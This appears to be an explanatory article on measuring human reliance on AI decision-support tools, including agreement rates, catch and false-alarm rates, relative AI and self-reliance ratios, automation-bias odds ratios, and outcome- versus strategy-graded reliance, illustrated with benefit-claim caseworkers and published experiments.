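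The bail trial also compared decisions with what happened afterwards. This is difficult because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the recommendation, both groups contain the same share, apart from chance, of people who would appear in court and commit no crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them receive unnecessary cash bail. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either rate. This requires that the person arrested doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, so that the recommendation can affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

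Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its recommendations, but they found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The tool's recommendations alone tended to be less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because they called for cash bail too often.

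## Why is high agreement with an accurate system not overreliance in itself?

Two people who are usually right will usually give the same answer, even if they never speak to each other. The same goes for a caseworker and a tool. Suppose the caseworker decides 90% of housing claims correctly and the tool is right on 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent. With only two possible decisions, grant or refuse, they match when both are right and when both are wrong:

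0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

They agree on 86% of claims, although the caseworker has never seen a suggestion.

The agreement expected between two independent observers rises with their accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, puts it at 90.5% when each is right 95% of the time and about 60% when each is right 72% of the time. An agency that trains its staff better or buys a more accurate tool should therefore expect more agreement, even if nobody relies on the tool more than before.

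As with payment estimates, the errors may well not be independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) derives the range of possible agreement between two observers whose accuracies are fixed. If each is right more than half the time, agreement is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 1, and at most 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. With a caseworker at 90% and a tool at 95%, agreement is 85% if they never err on the same claim, and 95% if the caseworker errs on every claim that the tool gets wrong. So even 95% agreement could arise without the tool influencing the caseworker.

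Statisticians have a standard correction for agreement that would occur by chance. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns the consistency of firearms examiners, traces it to a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen calculated the agreement expected by chance from how often each party chooses each option. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge gave signature bonds in 75% of the cases where the tool's recommendations were hidden from the judge, and the tool recommended them in 64%. Choosing independently at those rates, the two would agree 57% of the time, which accounts for much of the 70% agreement in those cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.30.

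When researchers know the correct answers, they can instead calculate expected agreement from the two accuracies, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) does for pairs of classifiers. If the caseworker and the tool agreed on 93% of claims, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.86) / 0.14, or 0.5. This might only mean that the same claims are hard for both, because the expected agreement of 86% assumes independent errors. The formula for randomly withheld suggestions looks the same, but its baseline comes from real decisions that people made without a suggestion, so it can estimate the share of would-be disagreements that suggestions changed.

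### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each decide the same 1,000 claims using a tool whose suggestions are right on 950 of them. Reviewer A reads the files, overrides 40 of the 50 wrong suggestions, and mistakenly overrides 10 correct ones. Reviewer B accepts every suggestion. Reviewer C has heard that managers are suspicious of people who never disagree, so C overrides 50 suggestions picked at random. On average, 2.5 of those suggestions are wrong and 47.5 are correct.

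| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a correct suggestion | 940 | 950 | 902.5 |
| Agrees with a wrong suggestion | 10 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Overrides a wrong suggestion | 40 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Overrides a correct suggestion | 10 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Final accuracy | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.5% |

A and C have the same agreement rate, but A gets 20 claims wrong and C gets about 95 wrong. A manager who used the agreement rate to look for problems would pick out B, even though B's claimants get better decisions than C's. If the manager then told everyone to override at least 5% of suggestions, B could comply by overriding the way C does, which would prevent two or three errors and cause almost fifty.

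### What the agreement rate does and doesn't fix

The four kinds of decision in the table are the building blocks of the framework by Schoeffer and colleagues. It covers yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong suggestion always produces the right answer. With everything expressed as a share of all cases, four identities hold:

agreement rate = correct agreement + wrong agreement

override rate = correct overrides + wrong overrides

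tool accuracy = correct agreement + wrong overrides

final accuracy = correct agreement + correct overrides

A correct override is an override of a wrong suggestion. The tool's accuracy includes wrong overrides because the tool was right in those cases and the reviewer spoiled the result. Subtracting the third identity from the fourth gives:

final accuracy = tool accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

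For A this is 95% + 4% − 1% = 98%, and for C it is 95% + 0.25% − 4.75% = 90.5%. Reviewers improve on the tool only if they make more correct overrides than wrong ones.

The identities also allow someone to work backwards. The override rate is the sum of correct and wrong overrides, and the gap between final accuracy and tool accuracy is the difference between them, so:

correct overrides = (override rate + final accuracy − tool accuracy) / 2

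Schoeffer and colleagues used this approach to reconstruct what participants did in published experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, people who saw one type of explanation agreed with 85.9% of the suggestions from a tool that was about 67.4% accurate, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. This means they overrode the tool correctly in 4.1% of all cases and wrongly in 10.0%. Overriding the same number of suggestions at random would have given an accuracy of about 62.5%, so these participants resembled reviewer C. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, participants who saw no explanations agreed with only 59.6% of suggestions from a tool that was 57.1% accurate. They made slightly more correct overrides (21.4% of all cases) than wrong ones (19.0%), so they were slightly more accurate than the tool.

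If someone knows only the tool's accuracy and the agreement rate, they can still calculate a range for the final accuracy. It is highest when as many overrides as possible hit wrong suggestions, and lowest when as many as possible hit correct ones. As long as the reviewer overrides no more cases than the tool gets wrong, all the overrides could be correct or all could be wrong. The range is then:

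tool accuracy − override rate ≤ final accuracy ≤ tool accuracy + override rate

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers a tool that is 66.7% accurate and people who agree with it 90% of the time. Overriding the tool in the other 10% of cases can raise or lower accuracy by at most 10 points, so final accuracy lies between 56.7% and 76.7%. The paper prints a wider interval, which doesn't follow from the identities. For A and C, the range is 95% plus or minus 5 points, or 90% to 100%. A is near the top because A has good discrimination, and C is near the bottom.

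When a reviewer overrides more cases than the tool gets wrong, some of the overrides must be mistakes. If a reviewer agrees with the same 95% accurate tool only 85% of the time, they override 15% of its suggestions. Even if those overrides include every wrong suggestion, they also include correct suggestions in 10% of cases, so the final accuracy can't exceed 90%, compared with 95% from accepting every suggestion.

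Schoeffer and colleagues show that a reviewer can beat the tool only if:

agreement rate > 2 × tool accuracy − 100%

To be more accurate than a tool that is right 70% of the time, a reviewer has to agree with it in more than 40% of cases, which is hardly a constraint. At 95% accuracy the threshold is 90%, and at 99% it is 98%. A reviewer who decided every case correctly would agree with the tool exactly as often as the tool was right. Good review therefore requires high agreement with a very accurate tool, so it would be odd to treat that agreement as a symptom of bad review.

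An agreement rate higher than the tool's accuracy does show a problem, because some of the accepted suggestions must have been wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest this as a general definition of overreliance. By that definition B overrelies, and the excess of 5 percentage points corresponds to the 50 wrong suggestions that B approved. But C, at exactly 95%, does not overrely, despite having approved 47 or 48 of the same 50. An agreement rate at or below the tool's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer rejected all the wrong suggestions.

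### Becoming more accurate by agreeing more

If a caseworker is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims, a tool is right on 95%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of claims. Only the tool is right on 9.5% of all claims, and only the caseworker is right on 4.5%. If the caseworker always accepts the tool's suggestion, their accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, even though they haven't learned anything about which suggestions to accept. The more accurate party is right in most disagreements even when errors aren't independent, because the difference between those two shares always equals the difference between the two accuracies.

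A new screen layout, a training session or an explanation beside each suggestion can therefore raise accuracy simply by making people accept suggestions more often. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that is 70% accurate and people who accept half its suggestions at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One imagined explanation lowers their agreement rate to 30%, and they accept only correct suggestions but still reject many correct ones. Another raises the rate to 90%, and every suggestion they reject is correct. Final accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so the two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

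Something similar happens in real data. *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, pools ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people's first answers differed from its answers in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply that people ended up right in roughly 74% of cases, so they would have been right slightly more often if they had copied every suggestion.

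The researchers compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but also 53% of the time when it was wrong, so they were much worse at rejecting wrong answers than people who received the suggestion directly. Overall accuracy was still about 4.5 percentage points higher, because the disagreements in which the AI was right outnumbered the others by about 21 to 13.

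In one of the ten datasets, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but the accuracy gap was so large that they could have gained a lot by following the AI more often anyway. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) missed even more of the potential gain. They reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing answers from an AI that the researchers had described as about 76% accurate. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

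The effect also works in reverse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 450 freelance workers categorised images with AI recommendations, and an evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Workers whose switching was visible switched less often (26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4%, compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but their first answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no more selective about which recommendations they adopted.

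The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and paid them according to the accuracy of the person they were matched with. The raters still marked people down for using the AI. Adopting three more recommendations hurt a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer. If a benefits office displayed each caseworker's agreement rate on a dashboard, caseworkers could react the same way, and some claimants would get wrong decisions because a caseworker wanted to look independent.

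More agreement doesn't help if the extra agreement is with wrong recommendations. In a pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people decided on loan applications with recommendations that were right in eight of twelve cases. Showing the predicted financial return of each option seemed to make people follow the recommendations more, especially the wrong ones. Each additional wrong recommendation someone accepts replaces a correct decision with a wrong one, so this kind of increase in agreement lowers accuracy.

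### High agreement doesn't clear a reviewer either

B's record looks excellent, with 95% accuracy, which is better than many colleagues would manage alone, and B probably also gets through more claims than anyone else. Raees and Papangelis object to calling this appropriate reliance. They argue that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well but is merely complying with it. B approves the system's suggestions without doing the review the agency is paying for.

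The accuracy gap between A and B grows when the tool gets worse. Suppose the income limit for housing support changes, nobody updates the tool, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. B's accuracy also falls to 80%. If A still catches four in five wrong suggestions and overrides about 1% of correct ones, A's accuracy falls only to about 95%. The gap therefore grows from 3 percentage points to about 15. It would be narrower if A were worse at spotting this new type of error, which is possible, but B has no chance of spotting any.

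Their agreement rates also diverge, with A's dropping from 95% to about 83% and B's staying at 100%. A manager who took high agreement as a good sign would start to worry about A just when A's work mattered most.

The number of cases matters as well. If each suggestion has a 95% chance of being right, a flawless reviewer will agree with all of the next 20 suggestions about 36% of the time, because none of them is wrong. Unbroken agreement over so few cases is weak evidence of anything. Over 1,000 claims, it is strong evidence that the reviewer missed errors, if the agency knows the tool's accuracy, because a reviewer can't have corrected more errors than the number of suggestions they overrode.

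Good results over a short period can mislead in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a tool is right on seven cases out of ten and a reviewer overrides three at random, the reviewer will beat the tool about 18% of the time. A team leader who checked only ten of C's claims might therefore be impressed. The reviewers differ much more clearly on the 50 wrong suggestions, of which A accepted 10, C accepted 47 or 48, and B accepted all.

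## How often do people accept suggestions that are wrong?

Agreement-when-wrong is the share of wrong suggestions that become the final decision. It is 20% for reviewer A, 100% for B and about 95% for C. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer overrides, so A's is 80%.

A reviewer can score perfectly on agreement-when-wrong by overriding every suggestion. A reviewer D who did this would never accept a wrong suggestion, but would decide 950 of the 1,000 claims wrongly. To detect these errors, a manager also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer overrides.

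| Reviewer | Agreement-when-wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reads the files) | 20% | 80% | 1% | 98.0% |
| B (accepts everything) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| C (overrides 5% at random) | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| D (overrides everything) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |

B, C and D behave very differently, but each is as likely to override a correct suggestion as a wrong one. Their catch rates equal their false-alarm rates, so they have no discrimination. A's catch rate is 79 percentage points above A's false-alarm rate.

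Researchers often report only one of the two errors. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance. A training course that made staff suspicious of all suggestions would look like a success because agreement-when-wrong would fall, and the harm would appear only in the false-alarm rate.

### Judging used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a suggestion from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the suggestion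 was right for 75% of them.

Participants accepted 61% of the wrong suggestions and overrode 39%. They also overrode 28% of the correct suggestions, which were three times as common, so their overrides introduced about twice as many errors as they prevented. Their final accuracy was 64%, compared with the 75% they would have reached by copying every suggestion.

Some participants also saw a short written explanation of the suggestion. Explanations lowered the false-alarm rate from 30% to 25%. The catch rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Other participants saw the suggestion split into two assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. This lowered the false-alarm rate by a similar amount, but the catch rate also fell, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

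Showing the two assessments reduced the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0% on listings where they agreed, but made almost no difference where they conflicted. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the overall suggestion equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

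The group that saw both the breakdown and the explanations had the highest accuracy, at 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for the group that saw neither. It also accepted more of the wrong suggestions, 65% compared with 56%. The gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate was similar in the two groups, at about 12 and 13 points, so the extra information mostly made people agree more often with a tool that was usually right.

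### Would they have made the same mistake anyway?

Participants in the used-car experiment never judged a listing without a suggestion, so some of those who accepted a wrong one may have reached the same answer on their own. They clearly found the task difficult, since they gave the wrong answer for 28% of the listings where the suggestion was correct.

To find out how much of agreement-when-wrong is due to the suggestion, researchers need to know how often people make the same mistake unaided. Suppose a tool wrongly suggests refusing a claim, and 60% of the caseworkers who see the suggestion refuse. If 35% of similar caseworkers also refuse the claim without seeing a suggestion, only 25 percentage points are due to the suggestion. The same formula as for randomly withheld suggestions gives the share of people it misled, out of those who would otherwise have decided correctly:

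(0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.38

As before, this assumes that the suggestion didn't lead anyone to abandon an answer that matched it.

The unaided error rate has to come from the same cases or similar ones. A caseworker may be wrong on 10% of all claims but on 35% of those the tool gets wrong, because both lack the same document. Subtracting 10% instead of 35% would then double the apparent effect of the suggestion.

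If there are more than two possible answers, the unaided figure should also count only people who choose the wrong answer that the tool suggested. Someone who would have made a different mistake without the tool was still misled if they adopted its answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 100 people each attempted ten visual puzzles, working out the missing panel of a pattern. One group of 20 worked alone, and the other four groups saw suggestions that were right for six puzzles and wrong for four. One of these four groups, which received both suggestions and explanations from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the correct answer only 16% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

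Most of these failures would probably have happened without a suggestion, so they are not clear evidence of overreliance. The people working alone solved only 25% of the puzzles, although that figure covers all the puzzles and not only those that the AI got wrong, so the comparison is rough. Another group saw a different model's probability for each possible answer, and chose correctly on 37.5% of the puzzles where that model's suggestion was wrong. The probabilities may have helped people find a better alternative, but the differences between the groups that saw suggestions were not quite statistically significant.

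Someone can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer, so these percentages are not catch rates. The two measures match only when there are two options, as in the used-car experiment.

The researchers also gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with suggestions from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time. Adding the model's explanations increased acceptance of correct suggestions from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the suggestion was wrong, explanations increased the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. People who saw explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly overall, compared with 60% for the model.

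Explanations therefore seem to have improved discrimination on the logic questions but not on used cars, possibly because people can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. As Mishra and colleagues point out, their explanations offered no additional evidence about the car. The logic result needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong suggestions, so at least one of them may be a copying error. There was also no unaided group for these questions.

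### Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios

Recording a first answer makes it possible to separate people whom a suggestion misled from people who were already wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use first answers to define two ratios. Like the switch rate, the ratios leave out cases where the first answer matched the suggestion. For the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to a correct suggestion / all cases with a wrong first answer and a correct suggestion

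relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite a wrong suggestion / all cases with a correct first answer and a wrong suggestion

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a caseworker's first answer differs from a tool's suggestion on 100 claims. The tool is right on 60 of them and the caseworker on 40.

| | Switches to the suggestion | Keeps first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
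| Suggestion right, first answer wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Suggestion wrong, first answer right | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 16/40, or 0.40. The caseworker decides 45 + 16 = 61 of the 100 claims correctly, just one more than if they had always followed the tool (60) and 21 more than if they had never followed it (40).

The caseworker can, however, tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. They switched on 75% of the claims where the tool was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, 69 claims in all. Switching on 69 claims at random would have left them right on only about 54 claims overall.

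If someone switches at random, the two ratios add up to about 1. For example, a person who switches 30% of the time regardless of who is right will have a relative AI reliance of about 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.7. A sum above 1, such as the caseworker's 1.15, therefore indicates some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

The ratios don't show whether the caseworker should be overriding the tool at all, because that also depends on how often the tool is right when they disagree. If p is that share, and the person always ends with either their first answer or the suggestion, then:

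accuracy in disagreements = p × relative AI reliance + (1 − p) × relative self-reliance

If the ratios stayed the same but the tool were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the caseworker would be right on 60 + 8 = 68 claims, compared with 80 from always following the tool. So if an agency switched to a better tool, both ratios could stay the same while its staff went from doing slightly better than the tool to doing much worse than it.

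Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the tool is more accurate than either the person or the tool alone. They don't expect anyone to score 1 on both ratios, because some of the tool's errors have no pattern a person could detect. If all its errors were like that, the best policy would be to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the tool.

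### What the ratios show in experiments

The same researchers tested the ratios with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each of 16 reviews, saw an AI suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half the suggestions were wrong. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72.

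Participants mostly kept their own answers, whether they or the AI were right. They switched to the AI's suggestion in 30% of cases when it was right and they were wrong, and in 28% when it was wrong and they were right. The researchers take the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong suggestions, but such a small difference gives little support for that. Among other participants, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was higher, at 0.39, while relative self-reliance was about the same, at 0.69. That is some evidence that they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, although the difference in AI reliance was only just significant.

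High relative self-reliance can simply mean that people rarely change their minds. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an experiment with 126 people in which explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance but lowered relative AI reliance. Reporting only the first effect would have made the explanations look like a clear improvement.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found that people were much better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, with an AI that was right on seven. People who saw only the AI's suggestions accepted 41% of the correct suggestions when their own first answer was wrong, and gave up only 11% of their correct answers when the suggestion was wrong. They had a reference picture of each species,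 which probably made suggestions easier to check. Another group also saw similar photographs with the influential features highlighted. This group followed more of the correct suggestions but gave up more than twice as many correct answers, and its final accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 66.9% for suggestions alone.

The type of error can matter as much as the number of errors. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease that they had been told was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue, and picked cases so that each tool was wrong half the time. Relative self-reliance was higher with the dengue-heavy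 tool than with the balanced one (0.75 versus 0.58), but relative AI reliance was much lower (0.12 versus 0.55). Relative self-reliance on its own would suggest that people used the dengue-heavy tool better.

The table shows the share of correct answers that people gave up, which is one minus relative self-reliance, so that the two columns are directly comparable.

| Experiment | Switched to a correct suggestion after a wrong first answer | Gave up a correct first answer after a wrong suggestion |
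|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues), suggestions only | 30% | 28% |
| Hotel reviews, with explanations | 39% | 31% |
| Birds (Casolin and colleagues), suggestions only | 41% | 11% |
| Birds, with highlighted examples | 50% | 27% |
| Diseases (von Felten and colleagues), balanced tool | 55% | 42% |
| Diseases, dengue-heavy tool | 12% | 25% |

With the dengue-heavy tool, people were about twice as likely to give up a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, which is worse than switching at random. von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the tool's bias and stopped relying on it. That would explain why they followed so few correct suggestions, but not why they gave up correct answers twice as often.

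Averages can also hide differences between people. Schemmer and colleagues define the ratios over all cases together, so people who often start out wrong count for more. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants. One gets a single chance to correct a mistake and doesn't take it, while the other gets two chances and takes both. Pooling the cases gives a relative AI reliance of 2/3, but averaging the two people's ratios gives 1/2. They therefore calculated each person's ratios first. For people with no relevant cases, whose ratio was 0/0, they entered 0.5. An agency comparing its staff would do better to report that it has no data for those people.

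### Helpful and harmful influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, use first answers for a different purpose, to examine how far a system influences human decisions for better or worse. Their classification covers all eight combinations of right and wrong answers, including those Schemmer and colleagues leave out. The table compares both classifications with the usual working definition, which is based only on the suggestion and the final decision.

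| First answer | Suggestion | Final decision | Working definition | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
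| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

Cabitza and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean giving up one's own answer in favor of the suggestion, so it can be beneficial. Elsewhere the word nearly always means a mistake, so a report that uses their labels needs to explain them.

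The full classification has the advantage of including cases where a suggestion confirms a person's first answer, which can raise confidence and discourage further checks. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) try to capture this by asking people how confident they are before and after the suggestion. They count it as a good response if confidence falls when both the person and the tool are wrong, or rises when both are right.

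To summarise harmful influence, this group of researchers uses odds ratios instead of Schemmer and colleagues' proportions. Their measure of automation bias compares how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion with how often they kept it:

automation bias = [gave up / (N − gave up)] / [kept / (N − kept)]

Here N is the total number of cases, including those where the first answer matched the suggestion. Suppose the caseworker with 100 disagreements also had 200 claims where the first answer matched. The caseworker gave up 24 correct answers and kept 16, so automation bias is (24/276) / (16/284), or 1.54. A value above 1 means that wrong suggestions misled the caseworker more often than not. Self-anchoring bias, the corresponding measure for correct suggestions, applies the same formula to the 15 the caseworker rejected and the 45 they accepted, which gives 0.30.

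The two approaches use much the same information. Automation bias is 1 when relative self-reliance is 0.5. (Campagner and colleagues write that this happens when relative self-reliance is 0, but that doesn't follow from their formula.) Campagner and colleagues prefer the odds ratio partly because it uses the whole sample. But the additional cases are those where the person and the tool agreed, so they don't show how people respond to disagreement. They can still change the result. Without the 200 matching claims, the caseworker's automation bias would be 1.66 instead of 1.54, even though the caseworker's responses to disagreement would be the same. Casolin and colleagues chose the proportions because they are easier to interpret, and an agency would probably find them easier too.

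### Clinicians

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four earlier studies with more than 300 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The clinicians looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, interpreted heart traces, looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, or assessed video from inside the bowel. In each study they gave an initial answer, saw a tool's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The tools were right in 70% to 80% of cases, and none was a language model.

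The results show how misleading agreement-when-wrong can be without first answers. Clinicians' final answers matched the suggestion in 79% of decisions, and 12% of those matches were wrong, so about 9% of all decisions repeated a wrong suggestion. Since the tools were wrong roughly a fifth of the time, agreement-when-wrong was almost 50%. But the published rates imply that clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion in only about 2% of all decisions. In most of the other cases where their final answer matched a wrong suggestion, they had made the same mistake before seeing it.

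Across the four studies, automation bias was 0.19 and self-anchoring bias was 2.0. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, clinicians kept a correct answer about five times in six when the suggestion was wrong, but corrected a wrong answer only about one time in three when the suggestion was right. Underreliance was therefore more common than overreliance, as it was among the dermatologists who judged skin lesions.

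The overall figures come mostly from the bowel study, which had 274 of the participants, and the other studies had quite different results. The 12 radiologists reading MRI scans had an automation bias of 0.02 but a self-anchoring bias of 6.94, because they hardly ever changed their minds. They were already 79% accurate, about the same as the tool, so following it more often would have helped only if they could tell which suggestions were right. The 21 people reading heart traces were 56% accurate alone, while their tool was 70% accurate. They accepted about half of the suggestions that could have corrected a mistake. Seven orthopaedists reading X-rays did well on both measures, but each read only 12 images.

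### How far the evidence reaches

Few studies in this area involve professionals. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople, and in almost half, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Seven studies used simulated AI systems. The studies mostly measured reliance in a single session, so they provide little evidence of how it changes after months of using the same tool. Raees and Papangelis also found little work on measuring appropriate reliance on generative AI.

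The evidence on first answers is better. Twenty of the 22 studies recorded them, so most could distinguish people who were misled from people who were already wrong. Ten reported relative AI reliance. But the results may not apply to caseworkers who see the suggestion from the start.

Wrong suggestions were also very common in these experiments, making up 25% of the suggestions about used cars, 40% of those for the puzzles and logic questions, and half of those about hotel reviews and diseases. Researchers include this many on purpose so that they can measure how people respond to them. A caseworker whose tool is 95% accurate sees one wrong suggestion in 20 and may be less alert to errors than someone who sees one every few minutes, but these experiments can't measure the size of any difference.

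Rare errors also make the measures less precise. Suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 claims and the agency learns which of the 50 wrong suggestions they accepted. If they accepted 10, agreement-when-wrong is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The two ratios also use only a small share of the claims. If the caseworker is right on 90% of claims alone and their errors are independent of the tool's, relative self-reliance depends on about 45 claims and relative AI reliance on about 95. A team of ten could collect that many in a tenth of the time, but the average would hide differences between its members.

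## Should reliance be judged by the outcome or by what the reviewer could know?

Agreement-when-wrong counts every wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepts, even if nothing in the file could have revealed the mistake. Suppose a claimant sends in a convincingly forged payslip. The tool suggests "grant", the caseworker compares the payslip with the income limit and agrees, and an investigation exposes the fraud a year later. Under the usual working definition, this counts as overreliance, even though the caseworker did everything the job requires.

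*In Search of Verifiability*, by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, calls this outcome-graded reliance because the verdict depends on how things turned out. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if they accept a suggestion when the tool is more likely than they are to be right and reject it when the tool is less likely. By this standard, it can be reasonable to accept a suggestion that proves wrong.

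In one of their examples, two loan applications are identical in every detail. The tool predicts that neither applicant will default, and a loan officer accepts both predictions. One applicant repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, the first acceptance counts as appropriate reliance and the second as overreliance, although the officer could not have told the applications apart.

In another example, a person who is right 60% of the time uses a tool that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure about a case, they should accept the suggestion. Over 100,000 cases, the tool would make about one mistake, and the person working alone would make about 40,000. Under outcome grading, accepting that one wrong suggestion still counts as overreliance.

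These objections matter most when someone is judging a single decision. Over hundreds of claims, mistakes that nobody could have spotted should affect all reviewers about equally, so the difference is still informative if reviewer A accepted 20% of the wrong suggestions and reviewer B accepted all of them. But a manager shouldn't expect anyone to reach 0%. Chance also plays a smaller part in benefit claims than in loans, because a claimant's income is already either over the limit or not, while a borrower's default depends on future events.

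### Whose expectation counts?

Strategy grading needs an estimate of how likely the tool and the person are to be right. The simplest estimate uses only past performance. Fok and Weld also consider the details of the case. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail on snowy landscapes, so they override it there. The suggestion itself can also inform the estimate. A caseworker who knows that the tool is almost never wrong when it suggests "grant" can focus on checking refusals.

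Whether accepting a suggestion counts as appropriate can depend on which information is considered. Suppose the tool is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and the caseworker would be right on 900. Going by overall past performance, the caseworker should accept every suggestion. But suppose the rent changed recently in 100 of the claims, and the tool is right on only 60 of those and 890 of the other 900. The caseworker is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Given this information, they should accept the suggestion on the 900 standard claims and use their own judgment on the 100 with a new rent. That would give 890 + 90 = 980 correct decisions instead of 950.

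Reviewer B, who accepts everything, relies appropriately if only past performance counts, but not if the rent changes count as well. B doesn't know which claims have a new rent, but only because B doesn't open the files. Strategy grading therefore excuses B only if it ignores information B could easily have had. If the standard used only what reviewers happened to know, they could meet it by knowing as little as possible. A better standard uses what a reviewer would have known after a reasonable look at the file.

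*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to a reviewer from whether the reviewer notices them. A careful reviewer could notice a rent change on the second page of the file, but could not tell that the payslip was forged, because nothing in it indicates forgery.

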